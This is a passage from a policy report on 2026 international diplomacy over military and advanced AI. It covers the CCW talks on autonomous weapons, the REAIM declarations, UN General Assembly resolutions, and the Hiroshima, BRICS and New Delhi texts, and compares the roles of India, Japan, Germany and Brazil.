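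They accepted it after removing or softening provisions that most other states supported. One person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Magnus Løvold quotes the remark in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), a report for the newsletter Spoiler Alert.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of what remained. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude systems when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. Under these elements, armed forces should keep the weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an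 operation. They should also be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. The elements also rule out passing responsibility for using a weapon to a machine.

These are sensible precautions, and India wanted several of them to be no more than voluntary. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but did not appear in the final text. This was a loss for Germany, because its two-tier approach needs an agreed list of banned weapons.

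### The rival mandates

The group's mandate ended with the Review Conference, so the parties had to decide what would come next. Four positions were on offer.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements in the negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Their proposal took the September elements as its starting point and contained no prohibitions of its own.

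The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, allowed two years for the same goal in his draft. He released it on 23 October and began closed consultations five days later, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

Britain, France and Germany took a middle position. They wanted negotiations to begin but would have left the legal status of the result open. This position was close to the wording that Germany and France had signed with Brazil a year earlier, but it separated all three from Brazil on the main point of the 2026 conference.

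The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments can revise such a text more easily as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under the timetable, a first version might not appear until the end of 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about speed.

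| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and six other states | Draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | Draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029; report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the annual meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

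The adopted mandate combines Schialer's deadline with the American number of meeting days. The experts will therefore have 20 meeting days to finish their work, fewer than under any proposal. The seven states had asked for 25 days, while Schialer's draft and the American one would each have allowed 30 before the first full text was due.

### Five days in November

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traces the dispute to the rights of observers. Diplomats had expected the dispute. On the eve of the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia would object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, a move that would particularly affect the European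 Union. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞, and they also failed to agree on part of the final declaration.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. The table shows how the wording changed afterwards, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

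| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
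| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The treaty's supporters gave up its legal force first. By two in the morning they had stopped asking for a protocol and were asking only for negotiations on something that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone within ninety minutes. Other delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Whether or not this was true, it meant that no offer from the others could have secured the word "negotiate".

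The session ended just before 5 a.m., according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises.

The majority, which wanted rules, accepted the weaker mandate because it had more to lose if the talks failed. Under consensus, Brazil or Austria could have blocked the weak text, just as Russia had blocked the strong one. Stop Killer Robots had urged them to do so, and called any mandate for less than a protocol a waste of resources. But the old mandate was running out. If the conference had ended without a decision, the experts would have had no further task, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would have stopped. Russia could have accepted that outcome, and the United States probably could have too.

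A consensus rule can let a minority prevail over a majority. Every party has the same veto, but it is most useful to a government that prefers the status quo to any likely agreement.

### What the mandate requires

日本時事新聞 describes the final document, which will be numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11, based on the adopted version on the UN disarmament office's website. The conference endorsed the September elements and told the experts to turn them into an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and explain how states can put them into practice. The experts must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing further.

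The group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties that November, and the group will report in 2028. The report must make recommendations on the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

This is some progress from the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write the instrument itself rather than only collect its elements, and they have two years instead of three. The Swiss government, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", according to the legal news service Jurist. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).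 That reading is optimistic, since the delegates had just deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

The verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start and gave no state a veto, whereas the Geneva mandate does not specify a convention and gives every state a veto.

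A government that opposes a protocol therefore has several more chances to block it. It can object to the instrument's text or to a recommendation to make it binding, because the experts must adopt their report by consensus. If the recommendation survives, the government can object again when the parties meet in 2028. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to look elsewhere.

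### What India and Japan contributed

India and Japan each spoke at least five times at the experts' March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research. Much less is public about what they did in November, when delegates bargained over the mandate behind closed doors. Japan attended the conference, but 日本時事新聞 found no Japanese statement among the published documents.

The best guide to Japan's thinking is the view it sent to the United Nations in May 2024. Japan wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. It argued that rules made by consensus work better in a dangerous security environment and that all states with advanced technology must take part. By that reasoning, Japan could accept the November mandate without difficulty, although its policy may have changed in the two and a half years since that submission.

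India's position is harder to infer. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which submitted a paper to the conference calling for states to urgently pursue a legally binding instrument, but a paper from a large group of states is weak evidence of what each member would push for. India has never been so insistent when speaking for itself. In its November 2025 explanation of vote, it praised the expert group for dealing with the subject comprehensively and inclusively, and its working paper that year would have left regulation largely to national policy.

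Løvold, Jurist and AFP name only the United States and Russia as opponents of a treaty mandate. This suggests that India and Japan did not lead the resistance, but they may still have opposed a protocol, because a government that prefers a weak text can stay silent while others object.

### What the count of 98 measures

Halfway through the conference, campaigners announced that a large majority of states was on their side. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes these states as supporters in its headline, while Jurist more cautiously describes the same group as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. The difference matters because a government can be open to a treaty without committing to support one.

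Other counts produce other majorities:

- 163 states voted in the First Committee in October 2026 for a resolution calling on the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument".
- 130 states have at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research. Some of them do not belong to the CCW.
- 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, though some had not yet said that the result should be binding.
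- About a dozen supported a protocol within one year.

Support mostly shrinks as the question becomes more specific. The figure of 98 is good evidence that most governments at the conference did not share the American and Russian view, and the ICRC also spoke of an overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations. But the figure does not measure how many would negotiate without the great powers, or how many would have refused a weaker text, and no party among the 98 blocked the final mandate.

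### Whether firmer support would have changed the outcome

India, Germany and Japan could not have forced a protocol through the conference even if they had supported one, because Russia would still have had the right to object. Russia was still objecting after the treaty's supporters had given up the protocol.

They could have put more pressure on Russia and the United States not to block. Much of the pressure on Russia came from European governments that already impose sanctions on it and arm Ukraine. India is a major buyer of Russian weapons and oil, so Russia would have found a public Indian request for a protocol more awkward to refuse. Germany and Japan could have told Washington that they regarded binding rules as an allied interest. It is unclear how much difference this would have made. Three weeks earlier, only Belarus, North Korea and Israel had joined the United States and Russia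 in voting against the First Committee's resolution, which suggests that neither Washington nor Moscow minds isolation very much.

A believable threat to negotiate elsewhere would probably have had more effect, because it would have given the treaty's supporters an alternative to accepting whatever Russia allowed. The CCW itself provides one way to do this. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 states) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every country, so no single government can prevent the conference from meeting.

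Seventy parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, so the majority does not depend on India or Japan, but it may depend on Germany. The working paper that Germany signed referred to negotiations "within the CCW", when everyone expected such negotiations to proceed by consensus. Agreeing to a conference over American objections would be a much bigger step for a NATO member. If Germany and five other parties among the 70 declined, there would no longer be a majority.

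Article 8 also has a weakness that the campaign's paper does not discuss. It provides that such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. If Russia and the United States attended, they would cite this to argue that new protocols also need consensus. Supporters could dispute that reading or move the talks to another forum with its own voting rules, but they would then need governments willing to continue without the main military powers.

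India is the least likely of the three to threaten to leave, because it would lose its veto by leaving. Japan's 2024 view suggests that it would also be unlikely to do so. A threat from either country would have impressed Washington and Moscow because it would have meant a change of policy, which also makes it a lot to assume in a counterfactual.

Another serious objection to leaving at all is that a protocol binds only the states that join it. If the United States, Russia and China stayed out, a treaty would exclude more than half of the world's military spending and many of the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan would be accepting duties while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. This argument is strongest against a broad treaty. A narrow ban on weapons that no human commands would restrict Japan little, because it has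 already said it does not intend to develop them.

States have used the CCW to ban a weapon before any army had used it in war. Its 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons, and by May 2026 it had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. But those countries had little invested in blinding lasers and could give them up easily, whereas autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine. The governments with the most advanced autonomous weapons have less reason to agree to limits each year that the talks continue.

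## Voluntary commitments on military AI

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. On other military uses of AI, governments have so far made only voluntary commitments. Germany and Japan have endorsed all the main ones since 2023. India has endorsed none, and Brazil appears to have endorsed none either. The split is surprising because India often prefers voluntary rules to binding ones, while Germany wants some autonomous weapons banned.

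### How a political declaration works

Before the 2026 REAIM summit, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations with help from UNIDIR, the UN's research institute for disarmament. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* records complaints about how earlier hosts drafted their texts. A few states first saw the previous summit's text at the summit, too late for a government that needs several ministries to approve an endorsement.

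Endorsement has an effect only if officials act on it at home, and the 2026 text, *Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026), gives them many suggestions. If an army wanted software that recommends targets, a defence ministry following these suggestions would assess the risks before using it, write testing requirements into the purchase contract and approve the software only for the uses for which it had been tested. Lawyers would check whether using it complied with international law. Commanders and operators would learn its limits in training, and the army would keep records that investigators could use after an accident. The ministry might also appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

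Nobody outside a government checks whether it keeps these commitments. The text contains no deadlines or reporting duties, and many of its suggestions begin with "consider" or "encourage". States would share information about their policies and weapons reviews only where this is "consistent with national security", which each state judges for itself. That leaves informal pressure, such as an ally, a journalist or a member of parliament asking why a ministry has not done what its government endorsed.

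Procurement is probably the most promising of these channels, because most states in the UNIDIR consultations expected to buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it, and a buyer can refuse a product that fails its tests. In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, Ariga (2026), of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, suggests that American allies make common standards for testing and auditing a condition of procurement. But Ariga also warns that allies who rely on American systems depend on American updates and testing, so they could use software that has not passed the safeguards they publicly support. This is a risk for both Germany and Japan.

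### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea launched REAIM in The Hague in February 2023 with a general "Call to Action". More than 50 states endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. India and Brazil did not sign, according to the news site WebJosh.

On the last day of that summit, the United States published a separate text that was meant to be more specific, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, endorsing states should, for example, build military AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. All EU states and Japan signed, as Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student study that UNIDIR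 commissioned.

The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a "Blueprint for Action" with more practical guidelines. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports that 96 governments attended. Of these, 61 endorsed the blueprint. The United States again did so, but China did not.

The United States and China did not endorse the joint declaration on military AI at A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed it on the day, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and by July the official list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 names. This is about half of the number of states that attended, compared with nearly two-thirds in Seoul.

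| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | Germany | Japan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

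The Spanish list includes 22 of the 27 EU members, but not Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. No BRICS member is on it. Pakistan, India's main rival, is on the list and also co-hosted one of the regional consultations, while India has avoided the process.

Delegates offered several reasons for the fall in support. Some told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign joint texts. Afina, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear their adversaries will not adopt them.

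Another possible explanation is that the UN had begun to compete with REAIM. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. But that shows only that the sponsors saw no conflict. In the UNIDIR consultations, a significant number of states wanted formal talks between governments to stay at the UN, particularly those with too few staff and too little money to attend both UN and REAIM meetings.

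### The General Assembly's separate track

The UN track began in 2024, when 22 states, including Brazil, Germany and the United States, introduced the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The UN did not list India or Japan as sponsors. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. By the April 2025 deadline, 31 states had replied, including India, Germany and Japan but not Brazil or the United States.

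The follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with all four countries voting in favour. The United States explained its vote against the resolution by promising to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

States and non-governmental organisations held the resolution's meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. These "informal exchanges" covered opportunities, risks, existing proposals for rules and next steps. The UN's disarmament office had to write a factual summary for the First Committee (UNODA), but the delegates did not have to agree on a text.

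The resolution won the support of 167 states, while only 45 have endorsed the A Coruña text. This is partly because a yes vote committed a government only to further discussion, whereas a government that endorses the A Coruña text accepts, at least on paper, that its armed forces should change how they buy, test and use AI.

### Why India and Brazil stayed out

Neither India nor Brazil appears to have explained publicly why it did not endorse the A Coruña text. Their other statements offer some clues, but not enough to tell whether they objected to the content or to the forum.

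India's reply to the Secretary-General, printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), does not mention REAIM. India supported efforts to "appropriately regulate" the development and use of military AI, but with conditions. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, it did not want rules on the technology itself. It also wanted rules to respect national jurisdiction and not restrict access to technology for development. The A Coruña text might seem to cover the technology itself, because under it states should build in responsible practices from the earliest planning stages.

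But that difference looks too small to explain India's absence. At the June exchanges the Indian ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that human judgement and oversight must be preserved "throughout the AI lifecycle", NDTV reported. The A Coruña text also leaves its measures to each government, which is how India would like many rules on autonomous weapons to work.

The forum is a more likely reason. India has a full vote at the UN and a veto in the CCW, whereas a REAIM host decides whom to invite and controls the drafting. Some participants in the UNIDIR consultations saw REAIM as Western-led and worried about double standards. India may share that view, but this is a guess, since Afina generally reports opinions by region rather than by country.

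There is more evidence that Brazil may have objected to the content, although this evidence too comes from the region as a whole. Several Latin American and Caribbean states disliked the Seoul text's reference to nuclear weapons, which called for human control over decisions to use them. They feared that setting conditions for nuclear use would make the weapons seem legitimate. States in the region also wanted more emphasis on preventing harm, and some thought it was contradictory to call greater lethality an opportunity for "responsible" AI.

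The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, and it describes the benefits of military AI as protecting people and improving decisions. Chile, Ecuador and Panama endorsed it. Brazil could have endorsed it too if it had objected mainly to the nuclear wording.

Brazil does not object to the subject. It co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, and in the 2025 First Committee it listed the responsible use of military AI among the causes it supports. It therefore seems to prefer to address the subject through the UN, though this is again an inference from its actions elsewhere.

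### Has endorsement changed national policy?

The UNIDIR consultations provide the most direct evidence that voluntary commitments have influenced national policy. Participants from several regions said that the texts from The Hague and Seoul had informed national strategies and guidelines for their armed forces. Some said REAIM discussions had also influenced their legal reviews of new weapons. In Africa, many governments began or finished strategies covering military AI in 2024 and 2025, and participants credited the 2024 regional consultations with encouraging this work.

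These reports are plausible but weak evidence. Officials at a REAIM consultation were judging REAIM itself, and two of its host governments, South Korea and Spain, funded the study. Afina does not name the states or quote any passages they took from REAIM texts. Governments in many regions were writing AI strategies in those years anyway, so the timing does little to show that REAIM influenced them.

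National policies may also lead to endorsement, rather than only result from it. Some states told UNIDIR that already having a national policy had made it easier to endorse, and others said they had held back because they lacked one. Endorsement would then partly reflect work that a government had already done.

India and Japan allow a rough comparison between a country that endorsed the REAIM texts and one that did not. Japan endorsed them, and its defence ministry now reviews risky AI projects before they go ahead. India endorsed none of them, but has its own framework for testing military AI. Both apparently had their own reasons to write such rules, since armies want equipment that works and that their soldiers trust. REAIM may still have influenced the details of Japan's rules, but India started similar work without endorsing any of the texts.

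The United States offers the clearest case of a commitment that did not last. It endorsed two REAIM texts and wrote the Political Declaration. But according to Ariga, its 2026 military AI strategy directs the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. This policy is hard to reconcile with careful testing and auditing, and a change of government was enough to bring it about.

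The Political Declaration also shows how much a voluntary programme depends on its sponsor. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, the American researchers Horowitz and Kahn describe the Declaration's work on training and expertise in other countries as "previously done" and suggest that REAIM take over some of it. They want middle powers to continue whether or not the great powers take part. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson doubts that such agreements affect what happens in war when the most powerful states openly ignore them. Both positions are reasonable, since REAIM could help Kenya or the Philippines buy AI more carefully without affecting American or Chinese targeting.

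### Preparing a treaty or replacing one

Supporters of voluntary texts say they would make a treaty easier to write, because governments can first agree on terms, try out testing methods and learn which safeguards armies will accept. REAIM has already helped to produce a UN process, since its founders took the subject to the General Assembly. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the June exchanges could grow into a permanent forum, though not easily. Campaigners used the exchanges to argue for a treaty. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a global process towards a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

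The opposing worry is that governments will endorse a declaration and treat the matter as finished. The A Coruña summit's response to the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up by the Netherlands, gives this worry some support. The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025. According to RSIS, the A Coruña text reflects two of them, on applying existing law and ethics and on keeping humans responsible. Governments can act on both of these alone. The text omits the other three, which would have needed a new treaty or institution: a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

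In Geneva in November 2026, the United States proposed a non-binding text on autonomous weapons as an alternative to a protocol. Nine months earlier, it had declined to endorse a non-binding text at A Coruña. The United States may therefore prefer voluntary rules and still reject a particular set of them.

Endorsing a REAIM declaration does not seem to change governments' views on a treaty. There is little sign that the states that endorsed the A Coruña text were less keen on a treaty than those that did not. Of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons within a year, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama had endorsed the text, while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand had not. Germany endorsed it and then asked for negotiations with an open legal outcome. Japan, which did not want legally binding rules in 2024, endorsed it too.

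The risk that voluntary commitments will replace a binding treaty is therefore greatest in the talks on autonomous weapons, where a binding text is a real option. No treaty is being negotiated on AI for intelligence, logistics or recommending targets, so a declaration would not displace one. REAIM's future is also uncertain, because the A Coruña summit ended without any indication that a fourth summit would follow in 2027.

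## Hosting summits and drafting texts on advanced AI

Japan, Brazil and India have each led the drafting of an international text on advanced AI. Japan did so as chair of the G7 in 2023, Brazil as chair of BRICS in 2025 and India as host of the AI summit in February 2026. All three texts are voluntary, and only the Indian one has the support of both the United States and China. Germany has not led the drafting of such a text and works mainly through the European Union and the G7.

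### What a host controls

A summit's host sets the agenda, writes the first draft, chooses the guests and organises the follow-up. The focus of the AI summits has varied with the host, as their names reflect. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, which dealt mainly with severe risks from frontier models. France held an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit, which dealt mainly with what AI could do for development.

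The first draft matters because other governments usually negotiate by amending it. They may have little time to do so, as some found at REAIM. If the host leaves a subject out, another government has to use time and goodwill to get it added.

Britain invited fewer than thirty countries to the Bletchley summit, including China but not Russia, and all of them endorsed its declaration. France and India invited many more to their summits, which partly explains why their texts had more supporters.

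A summit's host controls the follow-up only briefly, because the next host can drop the work. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, a study of Japanese science diplomacy, Takemi writes that summit declarations alone rarely lead to lasting cooperation.

A summit's host cannot control who signs its text, as France found in 2025. The organisers' draft leaked and disappointed people who had hoped for firm commitments on safety, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The American vice-president, JD Vance, then told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety."

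Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, supported the final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). India had organised the summit with France. The United States did not sign. The statement still referred to the environment and the UN, so France had not met all the reported American conditions. Britain also refused, but cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The weak wording on safety therefore did not persuade the United States to sign, and it may have contributed to Britain's refusal.

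### Japan and the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made generative AI a concern for most governments. At their summit in Hiroshima in May, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process. In October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and in December they approved both as part of a wider policy framework.

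The code lists eleven actions for companies rather than states. Developers should test a model before release, partly by having people try to make it misbehave, and watch for misuse afterwards. They should publish what the model can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. Where technically feasible, they should also help users recognise AI-generated material.

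This code is more specific about severe risks than the other texts that Japan, Brazil and India have led. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, find ways into computer systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider whether it could copy itself or train other models. But the code does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

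The United States supported the code through the G7. China and Russia have not joined the process.

Japan and its partners then created a way for companies to report how they apply the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, wrote a questionnaire for this purpose. The OECD tested a draft in 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The ten countries included Germany and Japan, but not India or Brazil.

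The OECD's reporting scheme opened in February 2025. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and the first round produced 25 in total, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged to take part. The OECD lists the companies that report but does not certify them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

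Another, more basic weakness is that outsiders can currently learn from a report what a company says about its testing, but often cannot tell whether that testing was any good. For later rounds, Observatorio Global UDLAP, based at a Mexican university, recommends, among other things, reports that are easier to compare and that separate what a company has done from what it intends to do.

In 2026 the OECD introduced a second version of the scheme, open to a wider range of organisations, including those that use or supply AI systems built by others. The OECD lists OpenAI, Mistral AI, the fashion retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP on its launch page. This wider group may make the scheme more useful to ordinary buyers of AI, but it also makes growth in participation a poor guide to the few companies whose models could cause severe harm.

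Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which started in May 2024. It had 59 members in November 2025, according to *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 it had 66 members, and a parallel group of partners included 38 companies and other organisations, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's action plan (2026). Members support the "spirit" of the process but do not promise to make the code law or to require their companies to report.

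Japan has kept work on its text going for three years, longer than most summit hosts manage. The Italian, Canadian and French chairs of the G7 each continued that work. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, takes over the chair in 2027, so the process may then depend more on Japan and the OECD.

### Brazil and the BRICS statement

Brazil made AI governance a priority of its BRICS chairmanship in 2025. On 6 July the group's leaders adopted a separate statement on the subject in Rio de Janeiro. They adopted it by consensus, so it had the support of China, Russia and India, but not of the United States, which is not a member. Xi Jinping sent the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, in his place.

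The leaders want the United Nations to be at the centre of global AI governance and each state to keep the right to regulate AI at home. They also support open-source technology, fair competition, the protection of personal data and help for developing countries that want to build and use AI.

A UN body that could inspect or restrict frontier models would have to override some countries' sovereign decisions, and the BRICS members did not agree to that. The central role they have in mind for the UN is closer to coordination and technical help, which China and India can both accept without outside supervision of their developers.

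The statement mainly covers the risks of bias, false information, job losses and environmental harm. It contains no tests for the most capable models, no limits on what companies may build and no system for reporting incidents. It differs clearly in this from the Hiroshima code. Brazil and India had also both endorsed stronger language at Bletchley less than two years earlier.

Seven weeks after the Rio summit, the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. BRICS support may have helped, but governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to set up both. The statement mainly gave developing countries and China a common position in later talks. It created no scheme comparable to the OECD reports. India took over the BRICS chair in 2026.

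### India and the New Delhi Declaration

India published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, after taking an extra day to collect more signatures. It was endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations, including India, Germany, Brazil and Japan. It was also the first main statement of the summit series since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed.

The declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, access to AI resources, energy use, science and trustworthy AI. Its practical initiatives, all voluntary, include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools and tests for making AI systems safer.

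The declaration treats safety mostly as a condition for public trust. It recognises that AI systems need to be secure and supports voluntary measures by industry, but it does not discuss loss of control or the misuse of frontier models to make weapons. This probably made it easier for the United States to sign. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and the declaration did not require it to accept any.

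India also obtained promises from companies. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. At the 2024 Seoul summit, by contrast, 16 companies had promised to define levels of severe risk at which they would not develop or release a model unless they could reduce the danger.

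The Indian promises are weaker on catastrophic risk, but they have some value for safety. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Portuguese, and most tests used to be in English. More testing in other languages could reveal such failures, though it would not help determine when a model is too dangerous to release.

Japan used the Indian summit to promote its own Hiroshima process. Its telecommunications ministry held an event in New Delhi on the Hiroshima reporting scheme with the OECD and the Indian company Infosys, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, Takaichi (2026) said that Japan "fully supports" India's aims. The Japanese text, *ＡＩインパクト・サミット 高市総理発言案（ビデオメッセージ）*, adds that a leading Indian AI company had become a Hiroshima partner. The summit and the Hiroshima process can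 therefore support each other, since India brings in many governments and Japan offers their companies a reporting scheme.

The next summit is due in Switzerland in 2027, and the Swiss government will decide how much of the Indian programme to keep. Japan also wants to host an AI summit. Macron welcomes Sanae Takaichi's plan to do so, according to *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of a Franco-Japanese statement.

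### Germany's route through the EU and the G7

Germany has had less need to host a summit because it helps write EU law, which binds companies that sell AI in Europe wherever they are based. During the final talks on the EU's AI Act in 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The EU still adopted binding rules, but lighter ones than the European Parliament had wanted.

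Germany helped write the G7's Hiroshima code. The group discussed frontier AI again at Evian in June 2026, where Macron asked democracies to cooperate on regulating it and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. But Germany cannot reach China, India or Brazil through the G7, because they are not members.

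Much of Germany's other cooperation concerns technology rather than rules. In November 2025 Germany hosted a summit with France in Berlin on making Europe less dependent on foreign digital services. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Germany and Canada started a Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which they plan to cooperate on AI research, secure computing infrastructure and skills. In October 2026 Germany and Japan agreed to hold a regular high-level dialogue on AI, as News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* reported.

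These projects give Germany partners and, if they succeed, more technical expertise for judging frontier models. They do not create obligations for anyone else. Germany therefore has more legal influence than the three hosts over companies that want to sell in Europe, but less over what the world's governments discuss together.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

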